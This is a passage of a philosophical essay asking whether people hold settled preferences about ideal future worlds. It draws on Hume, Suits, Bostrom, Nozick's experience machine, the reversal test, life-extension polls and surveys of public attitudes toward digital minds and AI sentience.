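David Hume argued in 1751 that justice, by which he meant mainly the rules of property, is useful only when goods are moderately scarce. If nature supplied everything in abundance, people would not divide up land, just as they don't divide up the air now. If food ran out completely, as in a shipwreck, people would grab what they needed to survive. Between these extremes, rules about who owns what prevent fights and make it worth growing things. John Rawls later made moderate scarcity one of the background conditions of justice. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this with Scheffler's view that a moderate shortage of time is a condition of having values at all.

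Hume thought that justice would not apply in a world of complete abundance, and that nobody would need to regret its absence. He called justice a "cautious, jealous virtue". Michael Sandel later gave a similar example of an affectionate family whose members rarely think about their fair shares. If they begin to insist on them because their affection has faded, they may act more justly without being better off.

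But the city would probably not be abundant enough for Hume's conclusion to hold. If copying were free and every resident, including the copies, made one copy each year, the population would grow a thousandfold in ten years, and resources that were plentiful for the first residents would soon run short. The planners would then have to limit copying or ration the energy that copies use, and either way they would need a fair rule. Some goods stay scarce however rich people become, because one person's gain is another's loss. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods, and they include high status and a house with the only view of the bay. Political power is also positional, so forty voting copies of one man would worry his neighbours.

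Hume also thought that justice requires rough equality of power. He imagined rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, and concluded that we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. Digital residents might be in that position if somebody else controls the machines they run on. Many people would say that torturing such a resident is unjust as well as unkind. They reject Hume's premise that justice has a point only under conditions such as rough equality, so for them part of justice applies to the city unchanged.

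### Work when nothing needs doing

If nobody needs to work, achievement seems harder to preserve than justice. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In a world of shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. In a world of deep redundancy, machines do these things better too. A pill keeps people fit and a robot is the better parent, so effort in general loses its practical purpose. The planners have promised only that nobody will need to work, so it is unclear how close the city will come to deep redundancy.

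Bernard Suits had already considered a world like this in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid the easy way of getting it there so that she can play golf. In Suits's utopia, machines meet every need, so the only activities left are games. A man can build a house for the sake of building it, although he could get one by asking. A scientist can work on a problem whose answer is already available, provided he does not look it up.

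John Danaher defends something close to this in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He accepts that automation cuts the link between people's efforts and the results that matter, but he thinks games keep much of what is good about achievement, including difficulty, skill and the chance of failing. Robert Nozick's experience machine, by contrast, would supply only the feeling of achievement.

Achievement can thus take a new form in games, but some of its value may not survive the change. Suits had doubts too. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper foresees that people who learn they are only playing will decide their lives are worthless. Consider a nurse who is proud of her work because her patients recover. If machines cured everyone, a nursing game with imaginary patients would offer her difficulty and skill, but she would no longer be helping anyone recover. Yet she would presumably not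 want people to fall ill again so that she could help them. Her concern for her patients counts in favour of the city, though her wish to be the one who helps may count against it.

Bostrom points to purposes that would survive even deep redundancy because they depend on who does something. If a girl wants her father to read to her, a machine with a better voice can't do it for him. These purposes require other people who care, but they don't require anything else to be scarce.

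### Changing the people

The city's planners might alter the residents as well as their surroundings, for example by making them cleverer or more even-tempered. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argued in 2001 that mortality makes people serious and lets them love beautiful things that fade and give their lives for something. He thought adding years could never satisfy the desire for more life, because that desire is really a longing for something else, such as wisdom or God.

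There is little sign that people today are less serious than their shorter-lived ancestors, but this is only weak evidence that seriousness doesn't depend on having few years. Much of the historical gain in life expectancy came from preventing the deaths of children, and no one has lived for three centuries.

Sandel's objection to genetic enhancement, in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), concerns control more than length of life. He argues that people should see their talents as partly a gift. Those who know their success owes much to luck have a reason to share with the less lucky. If parents chose their children's talents, successful people might come to believe they owed nothing to anyone.

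Sandel argues that solidarity depends on people being aware of luck, which counts against a world where everyone controls their own traits. A critic can answer that solidarity might instead rest on equal citizenship or on the fact that nobody chose her parents. Frances Kamm replied that people who enhance themselves may simply want the good results, with no general wish for mastery. Allen Buchanan objected to the appeal to human nature, which includes cruelty as well as love, so calling a trait natural doesn't show it is worth keeping. Familiarity doesn't show this either, and Bostrom and Toby Ord made that point with their reversal test for people who resist both an increase and a decrease in some trait.

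### How long people say they want to live

Survey answers often appear to support the presupposition argument. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) surveyed 2,012 American adults by telephone about treatments that would "slow the aging process" and let the average person live to at least 120. When asked whether "you, personally, would want these medical treatments", 56% said no and 38% said yes, although 68% thought most other people would want them. About half (51%) expected the treatments to be bad for society, and 41% expected them to be good.

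Very few respondents had thought about life-extending treatments, and 54% had heard nothing about them before the survey call. Their objections were mostly about the world they live in. Two-thirds expected longer lives to strain natural resources, and two-thirds thought only the wealthy would get the treatments. These are reasonable fears about the United States, but a person who says no because food will run out has not ranked a city with enough food. The 58% who called the treatments "fundamentally unnatural" may have had a deeper objection, though people can call something unnatural without minding it.

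Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked about 900 American adults whether they would use a treatment that let them live forever. The Lifeboat Foundation's *New study finds most adults would not take a life extension pill* (2021) reports that 33% would, 42% would not, and 25% were unsure. Despite the title, those who would refuse were not a majority. According to Slashdot, the youngest group would have chosen to stay 23 and the oldest group 42.

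Poll results look different when people are offered a middle option. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension* describes a YouGov poll of about 1,200 people in which 19% wanted to live forever, 23% wanted no more than a normal lifespan, and 42% wanted something in between. These polls asked different people different questions, so wording alone may not explain the gaps between their results.

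Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested this more directly in *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018) by asking the same people how long they would want to live under two assumptions. Their first survey covered 2,392 people in nine regions. When people were told to assume they would age at the normal rate, their median answer was 90 years. The median rose to 120 when they were asked to imagine "a magic pill of eternal youth", and only 29.3% wrote "forever".

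The rise from 90 to 120 suggests that people's first answer partly reflected an expectation that their bodies would wear out. Pew's results fit this reading. Only 9% of people chose more than 100 years when asked how long they would like to live, but 38% wanted treatments that would let them live to 120 or beyond.

The lower ceiling may still reflect the present world. The oldest person on record died at 122, so people who wrote 120 may have started from the longest life they had heard of. When Hornsey and colleagues repeated the survey in 27 countries with different participants, the medians for normal ageing hardly moved. In three of the nine original regions, the medians for eternal youth moved a lot:

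| Region | Normal ageing, first survey | Normal ageing, second survey | Eternal youth, first survey | Eternal youth, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 85 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| China | 90 | 90 | 199.5 | 120 |
| United States | 95 | 95 | 150 | 250 |
| Peru | 85 | 88.5 | 150 | 500 |

Chile's median desired lifespan with eternal youth rose from 127.5 to 150 years, and the other four regions changed about as little as Japan. A median can jump when many people write "forever" or a very large number, so the change in Peru may reflect a modest shift in opinion. Even so, people seem to have a much firmer idea of how long they want to live when they assume they will grow old.

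### How much of a good thing

Hornsey and colleagues also asked about other goods on scales from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 0 meant only sadness and 100 meant only happiness. The levels people considered ideal for themselves clustered between 70 and 80. More than a third of the first group wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted complete happiness. People in regions with a strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu, Jain or Taoist tradition chose more moderate levels, and their median ideal lifespan with eternal youth was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere.

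Here people were asked about a perfect world, and many chose less than the maximum. They might have considered that world and found constant happiness undesirable, or they might have applied a maxim that works well now, such as that too much of a good thing is bad for you. That maxim is true of cake and holidays because of the consequences of having too much of them. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right. Researchers could tell people that complete happiness would not make them careless or insensitive to others, and then ask again. Those who then chose 100 would have been applying a rule about the usual side effects of happiness, while those who still chose 75 would probably value some sadness for itself.

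### Losing a purpose and finding one

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report an Elon University poll from May 2026 that asked 1,505 American adults to choose between two statements about AI. Of those polled, 64% chose the statement that AI would undermine "our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by replacing human beings in most tasks, and 36% chose the statement that it would let people find "greater purpose and meaning in life" by freeing them from most routine tasks.

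The two statements differ in which tasks AI takes over as well as in the result. Someone who dreads losing "most tasks" might welcome losing the "routine" ones, and the poll gave her no way to say so. Both statements are also predictions. People may expect purpose to decline because they expect job losses and poverty, or because they think a life without necessary work is empty, and only the second belief counts against the city.

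The people making the prediction have also grown up in a world that rewards work. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that economic growth would eventually free people from the need to work hard, but he dreaded the adjustment because people had learned to strive over countless generations. If he was right, the 64% could be correct about how they would feel, while their great-grandchildren felt no loss. Their answer would then be good evidence of how people would feel during the change, but poor evidence of how people born after it would feel.

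That does not make the great-grandchildren the proper judges, since anyone can come to be content with what she grew up with. But it would be odd to demand that every acceptable future resemble the present. In the podcast *Mortality Matters*, Matthew Jernberg discusses Williams's requirement that an immortal future be recognisably human, and calls such a condition an objectionable conservatism. The woman can avoid both mistakes by saying which limit her objection depends on and whether she would want it back. Her objection was a rule for living with illness, hunger or old age if she would not restore them. But if she would restore some real need for people to help one another, even at some sacrifice, she has a preference about the city itself.

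## Why descriptions of ideal worlds put readers off

Someone who would never bring back illness or hunger may still read a description of the example city and feel that they would hate to live there. Readers have long reacted to ideal worlds this way. In a verse quoted in Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), the humorist Max Beerbohm looks into a book about Utopia and apologises for having mistaken the place for Hell.

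In "Can Socialists Be Happy?" (1943, published under the name John Freeman), George Orwell granted that everyone wants to abolish the war, poverty, dirt and disease that H. G. Wells left out of his imagined futures, but he doubted that anyone wanted to live in those futures. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, describes a similar reaction to a summary of *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Karnofsky thought that almost every sentence described an improvement for most people, but the summary as a whole made him picture fake smiles and pressure not to complain.

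Both men approved of each change individually but disliked the resulting world. Their dislike could reflect a genuine preference about whole worlds, since a person who judges a single change holds everything else fixed. But it could also come from the way people write about such worlds, in which case it would be poor evidence about the worlds themselves.

### Rival explanations

Stories usually need trouble. *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story* includes a formula by the literary scholar Jonathan Gottschall, in which a story consists of a character, a problem and an attempt to get out of it. A peaceful year therefore makes a dull novel, though most people would be glad to live through it. Karnofsky notes that *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, perhaps the most successful modern utopias, get most of their action from contact with hostile civilisations. Orwell suspected a deeper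 difficulty, that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast. His example was the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who seem happy because for once they have enough to eat. If writers only fail to describe happiness, the text is at fault, but if readers cannot imagine it, they have no clear idea of the world they are rejecting.

A description may also leave out what makes a life appealing. Karnofsky thinks people value many things about their lives that they can't easily name, so an invented world always seems to lack something. Le Guin, in *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), tries to avoid this by letting readers fill in the details of her joyful city. They can choose whether it has trains and central heating, and she suggests adding an orgy if it seems too wholesome. But extra detail from the author can make a world less appealing.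 *Walden Two* repelled Karnofsky more when he read that its members raise children communally and treat personal thanks as taboo.

Details like these put readers off partly because few people would choose the same way of life. Karnofsky surveyed several hundred people about a range of short utopias, and none averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. One that centred on government did very badly, although most respondents were on the political left. The best-rated one let people do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else, and it also promised happiness, strong friendships and enough money for everyone's needs. A version that didn't mention happiness or wealth still came third, which suggests that freedom itself was attractive. However, readers can imagine their own favourite life in such a description, so the respondents may have been rating hundreds of different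 worlds.

Readers may also be put off because they distrust the teller. After describing a summer festival in Omelas, Le Guin asks whether the reader believes in it. She then reveals that the city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, whom the citizens keep locked in a basement, and asks whether the citizens are more credible now. A reader who answers yes was put off at first because she didn't believe in the happy city, not because she disliked it.

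Readers may also give more weight to what they would lose, such as their friends and habits, than to what they would gain. Or they may understand the world perfectly well and find it bad. These explanations differ over what should make the distaste fade:

| Explanation | What should make the distaste fade |
|---|---|
| Stories need conflict | A description that is not a story, such as a timetable of an ordinary week |
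| The description leaves out too much | More detail about daily life |
| There is one scheme for everyone | A choice among several ways of life |
| Readers suspect the teller | A teller with nothing to gain, or one who admits the costs |
| Readers count their losses | Imagining that they already live there |
| The world is bad by their lights | Only a change in the world itself |

Yudkowsky, in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), adds that a future might disturb people because it is better. He thinks that a clever visitor from the eighteenth century, such as Benjamin Franklin, would probably agree that life had improved but still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. To explore this, Yudkowsky invented a world out of arguably good ideas that offended him, such as keeping science secret so that people don't spoil the discoveries for one another. He designed it as a place where he would not fit in, but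 he found himself drawn to it and started to think that getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea.

His distaste faded as he filled in the world, as the second explanation in the table predicts. But he was one author reacting to his own invention, and imagining it may have changed his standards rather than revealed a preference he already had. He also warns that an idea is not right just because it shocks people.

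### Leaving the machine

Someone who rejects a described world may dislike it or may want to keep the one she has. Philosophers have tried to separate these motives by changing which world people imagine they already live in.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick described an experience machine. A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and has whatever experiences she likes. She might believe that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life. Many philosophers took the expected refusal as strong evidence against hedonism, the view that a life is good for the person living it only to the extent that it is pleasant.

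De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking participants to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in an experience machine because of a mistake. In the wording that the McConnell Center (2022) reproduces, they could stay and forget the conversation, or go back to their real lives. Some participants were told nothing about their real lives, some that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

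The philosopher Dan Weijers wanted a case in which neither option was the status quo, so he asked people to advise a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and must now pick one for good. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. The table shows how many people chose the machine in each version. It also includes De Brigard's groups, whose figures come from The Chronicle of Higher Education.

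| Study | Where the person starts | What reality offers | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, using Nozick's case | Reality | The person's present life | 16% |
| De Brigard | Machine | Unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Machine | Prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Machine | Wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, with Boris | Half in each | Much less enjoyment | 55% |
| Rowland | Half in each | Equal happiness | 10% |

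De Brigard's explanation is that people value the life they already have, even if it is virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also considers risk aversion, which would make people wary of an unknown real life. The gap between 16% and 46% fits both explanations, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different people and wording. Weijers and De Brigard both recruited students, and De Brigard's samples were small.

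A preference for the status quo can't fully explain the answers, because the prison and Monaco groups started in the same situation and answered very differently. Someone may also have a good reason to stay in the machine. Everyone she remembers loving is there, and she has no reason to expect to find them in Monaco, so she may be attached to those people rather than to the status quo itself.

Rowland argues that many people value both pleasure and reality but give more weight to pleasure. This would explain why they choose reality when the two lives are equally happy and often choose the machine when it is much more enjoyable. Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, objects that Rowland did not let participants say that the two lives were equally good. He also objects that anyone with the slightest suspicion that reality matters would choose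 it if they could do so without giving up any happiness. Rowland had anticipated the first objection by asking people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference, and most described reality as mattering in itself. This is a fair reply to the first objection but not to the second, because a choice between equally happy lives can't show how much happiness people would give up for reality.

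So these people seem to have a fairly steady preference for reality when other things are equal, but no settled view of what it is worth. Similarly, the students in Ariely and colleagues' noise experiments ranked the noises consistently but had no fixed price for them.

### Refusing a different machine

Some people who refused Nozick's machine had not accepted his story as he told it. Weijers found that 34% of those who refused had rejected one of the story's assumptions, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others refused because they had responsibilities, although Nozick had specified that other people could plug in too. Guido Löhr found that, among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had either rejected an assumption or added something that was not in the story.

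Readers of utopias probably do the same. If the planners write that nobody in the example city abuses the power to copy, the woman may not believe it. Her distaste would then be for a city where somebody does abuse it. She may be right to doubt the planners, but she has not told them whether she would want the city they described.

Changing the device can also change people's answers. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people accepted a short version of Nozick's offer, and 53% accepted when a pill replaced the machine. Buscicchi points out that the pill, unlike the machine, leaves a person in touch with the world while making her feel wonderful. People who accept the pill and refuse the machine may be responding to that difference.

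All these cases concern one person's life. A 2021 study by K. Inglis came closer to asking about a world. Participants at a Chinese university imagined a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies constant pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that people should want to achieve. Buscicchi warns that some participants may have pictured boredom, which the story rules out, or felt disgust at a life resembling a drug user's. But the distaste is so widespread that dislike of the author's style is unlikely to explain it.

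### The reversal test

De Brigard asks the reader to imagine a different starting point. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) develop a related method, which keeps her actual starting point but reverses the direction of the proposed change. They use it to detect status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service wanted to keep it, and fewer than 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those with unreliable service, 58% wanted to keep it, and again fewer than 6% wanted to switch to the reliable service.

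The reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down, such as intelligence or length of life. If a person thinks an increase would have bad consequences overall, she should ask whether a decrease would have good ones. If she thinks both would be bad, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Most levels are not, so without an explanation there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried that much longer lives might be worth less but also did not want lives to be shorter. They think the Council should have given an argument for this position.

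People can sometimes give a good explanation. Evolution has probably made the human heart close to the best size for the body. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. Sandel may pass the test without an explanation, because he seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test" to deal with worries about risk and the disruption of changing. Suppose a poison in the water is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset it. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the poison clears, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless they prevent it. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water. But if it is good to let intelligence rise then, it is hard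 to see why the same rise would have been bad without the poison. The woman could ask the same about ageing. If pollution were about to shorten lives, she might welcome a treatment that offset this by slowing ageing, and she would hardly start polluting the air again once it was clean.

Some critics think the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord supposed. The two concede that it gives less definite results for large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a best one. The example city involves several large changes at once, and some of them, such as letting minds be copied, have no obvious opposite. The woman could still test her views on lifespan or working hours separately, but she might have a good reason to favour each change alone and reject the combination.

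Other critics deny that favouring what exists is a mistake. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can reasonably want to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly better, and Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that a bias towards what exists can be fully rational. Bostrom and Ord accept that preferring what one has need not be irrational. When students in one experiment were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, about 90% refused to swap, and Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may simply have grown fond of their gifts. However, they were concerned with ethical judgements, where a person's fondness for what she has should not settle which outcome is better.

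Fondness counts when the question is what someone prefers. The woman may want to keep the present world because it contains her friends and her street, and that can be a defined preference. But someone born in the city could be just as fond of the city. Their preferences are therefore evidence of what each would choose given the world she already lives in, but much weaker evidence that either would rank the other's world lower if she had a home in neither.

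### Disliking a text or a world

A reader may dislike a description of an ideal world because of the writing, what she would personally lose, or the world itself. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* compares revulsion at plugging in to a dead canary in a coal mine, a warning that people should heed. Miners could trust the canary because they knew what killed it, but revulsion at a described world could have any of these causes, and reading the description once does not show which.

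Reading several descriptions of the same city might show whether a reader dislikes the city or the way it was described. She could read the planners' brochure, then a resident's diary, then a report by someone who opposes the plan. If she hates the city in the brochure and likes it in the diary, her distaste was probably for the brochure. If she dislikes it in all three, and would also want to leave after imagining that she had grown up there, she very likely has a preference about the city. Her distaste is better evidence of a preference if she can name the feature she objects to. Some citizens of Ursula Le Guin's Omelas leave when they learn that the city's happiness depends on a child's misery, and no change of style would make the child's treatment acceptable to them. If she can't name anything, her distaste may still be a response to something real, since people value things they have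 trouble naming, but she has less reason to rely on it.

Attraction needs the same checks. Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness means not having toothache, and noted that overworked people pictured heaven as endless rest. Yudkowsky advises writers to imagine an ordinary day after the novelty has worn off, because never working again sounds wonderful to a tired peasant but may not be much fun two months later. If the woman is exhausted when she reads that nobody in the city needs to work, her enthusiasm may be mostly a wish for a holiday.

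## Public attitudes toward digital minds

Most residents of the example city are digital minds, and the woman's table has one column in which their welfare counts and one in which it does not. She may be torn between the columns because she doesn't know whether digital minds can feel anything, or how much their feelings would matter if they had any. Either kind of uncertainty, about facts or about values, can lead to the same survey answer.

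Suppose a woman taking a survey rates how bad it would be to harm a digital resident, from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (as bad as harming a human). She thinks there is an even chance that residents can suffer, and that harming one would be as bad as harming a human if they can and not bad at all otherwise, so she answers 50. New research then raises her belief that they can suffer to 60%, and she changes her answer to 60 although her values are the same. Her neighbour was always sure that residents could suffer, but he might also move from 50 to 60 because he has come to care about them more, which is a change in his values.

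If most people are like the woman, they already have a defined preference about digital minds, roughly that nobody should hurt a being that can suffer. Their answers would waver only because they are unsure which beings can suffer.

### Wanting a ban and wanting rights

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to animals and digital minds, has run the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults since 2021. Sentience usually means the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. In 2021, 58% of respondents supported "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", and 37% supported granting legal rights to sentient AI. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted about 24% and 15%.

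Supporting both is consistent, because someone can oppose breeding dogs that will be in pain all their lives and still want the law to protect any that are born.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, questioned 1,169 adults after the release of ChatGPT. Only nine of 93 comparisons with 2021 showed a significant change. People felt more threatened by AI and were more likely to think that existing systems could reason. Among respondents, 38% supported legal rights and 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect.

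Two figures are reported for support for a ban in 2023, 62% and 69%. The 62% figure continues the series that began at 58%, so it belongs to the statement about a global ban. That rise was not among the nine significant changes. The 69% figure appears in a summary of all the results, next to a figure for banning AI that is smarter than humans. It probably comes from a separate question in a second survey that the institute ran that year.

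Steady totals don't show that individuals kept the same opinions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The AIMS percentages also leave out everyone who chose "no opinion". That is a sensible way to avoid the made-up opinions people gave about Bishop's fictitious law, but it means the 38% is a share of only those who took a view.

In late 2024 the institute gave the survey to 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos and other survey panels, as before, and to 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Of the first group, 66% supported a ban, compared with 57% of the second. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and more used to AI, and it expressed less moral concern for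 AI and less fear of it.

These differences in background explain little of the gap, only about 4% of it for moral concern. People with more exposure to AI tended to express more concern, so by that measure the Prolific group should have scored higher. The two groups must differ in some way that the survey did not measure. This matters because most research on digital minds relies heavily on Prolific. A comparison between two randomly chosen halves of a Prolific sample can still be sound, but the sample's percentages may not describe the country.

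Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions a further AIMS survey in 2025 but gives no results.

### Eleven per cent

Support for legal rights looks much weaker in a more recent poll. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 77% of registered voters thought that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The latter share was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans, and 21% among people under 30.

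It would be a mistake to conclude that support fell from 38% to 11%, or that a change of wording produced the difference, because almost everything about the two surveys differs:

| | AIMS | Center Square |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The AI is sentient | The AI is advanced |
| Format | Agree or disagree with one statement | Choose between two positions or "not sure" |
| Date | 2023 | June 2026 |
| Sample | American adults | Registered voters |
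| People without a view | Left out of the percentages | 12%, counted |
| Support for legal rights | 38% | 11% |

The surveys' handling of people without a view makes little difference, since excluding them from the second poll would raise its figure only to about 13%. The premise could matter a great deal, because a voter who thinks no machine will ever feel anything can consistently support rights for sentient AI in the first survey and call AI a tool in the second. The second poll also combined separate questions in each answer, so someone who wants humans to control AI and also wants a law against tormenting it, as people do with dogs, had no answer that fitted.

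### Who should stop it

Support for a ban also varies between surveys. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. The source of participants does not explain the gap between this result and the AIMS figures, since Dreksler and colleagues also used Prolific, where 57% supported a ban six months later. People who took neither side explain at most part of the gap, because excluding them raises support only to 43%.

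The same survey asked whether developers should never choose to build such systems. This time 41% agreed and 31% disagreed, almost exactly the reverse. Each person rated seven statements picked at random from fourteen, so only some people rated both. The answers could reflect one consistent opinion, that building such an AI is wrong but the government should stay out of it. Or people may have felt vaguely uneasy about the idea and answered differently depending on whether the question mentioned the government.

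Support for a ban is weak evidence of how much people value digital minds, because some supporters may want to spare machines from suffering and others may want to protect people from the machines. Dreksler and colleagues say that their survey results cannot distinguish these motives. In that survey, 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Pauketat and colleagues had similarly found that fear of AI rose between 2021 and 2023 while support for protecting sentient AI fell slightly, though the fall was not statistically significant.

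### Definitions and the order of questions

Whether people consider an AI conscious also depends on what they take the word to mean. Dreksler and colleagues told participants that an AI has subjective experience if it perceives or feels things from its own viewpoint, so seeing and hearing count as well as pleasure and pain. They warn that a definition stressing pleasure and pain may make people more doubtful that an AI could qualify, and that people who have thought little about the subject may give unstable answers.

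All respondents first said which mental capacities consciousness, sentience and agency require, and predicted when AI would have them. They were then given the definition and four blocks of questions in random order. The random order prevents one block from always influencing another in the same way, but it cannot remove the influence of the opening questions, which may have led people to assume that machines will eventually have minds.

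People also gave forecasts in one of two formats, and the results conflict. Some estimated how likely it was that an AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, and the public's median for 2100 was 60%. Others named the year by which the probability would reach certain levels, and the public's median for 90% was 2075. Something that is 90% likely by 2075 can't be only 60% likely by 2100. The second format did not allow the answer "never", although the public's median probability that such an AI would never exist was 25%. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in the year when the probability passed one half, but the higher figures clearly depend on the format.

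The public and the researchers also disagreed about what would count as evidence of subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most of the researchers did not think so for any of the tasks on the list. If an AI turns out to be a good therapist, someone who shares the public's view has to conclude either that it has subjective experience or that therapists don't need it, and their values do not determine which.

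### What makes an AI seem conscious

Ladak and Caviola's *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments with 3,455 people, who imagined meeting future AI systems that look, act and function just like humans. On average they thought that even the most advanced system was about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. Their ratings rose in several cases:

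- Experts said that the system was conscious.
- Participants formed an emotional connection with it.
- It was an exact digital copy of a human brain.
- It had a physical body.
- It had started as a human and gradually turned into an AI, keeping its memories and other psychological traits.

The last case raised ratings the most. It seems to work like Chang's chain of sculptors, since the person is conscious at the start and no single step looks large enough to end her consciousness. Someone could still think that the resulting AI is conscious without thinking that she survived the change.

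Some of these influences are good reasons to change one's mind about a fact. If experts are convinced, a layperson has reason to be less doubtful, and a close copy of a brain seems more likely to do what the brain did. An emotional connection is a much weaker reason, because people also grow fond of things that are not conscious, such as old cars. If ratings rise for both good and bad reasons, further research on consciousness would not make the belief entirely stable.

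The average also hides how far people disagree. Many people gave the more advanced systems very low ratings and others gave very high ones, so few may have thought the AI was anything like an ant. Those at either end may have quite firm beliefs. If so, they would agree about how to treat anything that can suffer but still want opposite things for the city.

### A machine that enjoys a breeze

One way to separate beliefs from values is to change what people believe and see whether their moral concern changes. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) did this in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary assistant called Corion, which does calculations and searches for information. Some versions of Corion have moods and feel intense pleasure when a cool breeze enters the room, while others feel nothing.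 Some versions are autonomous, meaning that they can turn themselves on and choose their own goals, and others are not.

In the experiment that varied only sentience, people who read that Corion could feel rated its sentience at 69 out of 100, compared with 6 among those who read that it could not. The first group also expressed more concern for AI, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation on each of two measures, and one of these differences narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The two largest experiments confirmed a small effect on concern.

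A huge change in belief barely moved people's moral views, but this is weaker evidence against a firm value about suffering than it first appears, because the questions about belief were about Corion and the questions about moral concern were about robots and AIs in general. Learning that one imaginary assistant enjoys a breeze is a reason to treat that assistant well, but hardly a reason to apologise to a chatbot. The experiments would have been a better test if people had been asked how bad it would be to hurt Corion.

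The results for autonomy are harder to reconcile with a value that concerns only suffering. People who read that Corion chose its own goals became more concerned about AI. In the first experiment, this may have been because they inferred that it had feelings, as their ratings of its sentience rose by about 30 points. But in the two later experiments, people were also told whether Corion could feel, and autonomy still raised concern somewhat. In the largest experiment, concern was lowest when Corion had neither capacity. Either capacity alone raised concern, and having both did not reliably raise it further. So some people seem to care about whether a thing has its own aims as well as whether it can suffer.

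Describing Corion as sentient raised support for banning advanced AI in one experiment, lowered it in the next, and had no effect in the last and largest. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues suggest that news coverage or the labels "autonomous" and "sentient" might explain the reversal. The first two results were only modestly significant, so a simpler explanation is that the description never had an effect.

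### Four exchanges with GPT-4o

Another experiment did ask about harm to the beings it described. In an online study, 400 American adults rated chimpanzees and future "digital humans" on scales where 100 stood for a typical human. The researchers described digital humans as full simulations of people with exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure. Each participant then discussed one of the two with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue that harming such a being is as bad as harming a typical human. After four exchanges, participants saw their original ratings and could change them.

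| Rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How bad it is to harm a chimpanzee | 83.9 | 87.6 |
| How far a chimpanzee can suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| How bad it is to harm a digital human | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| How far a digital human can suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 |

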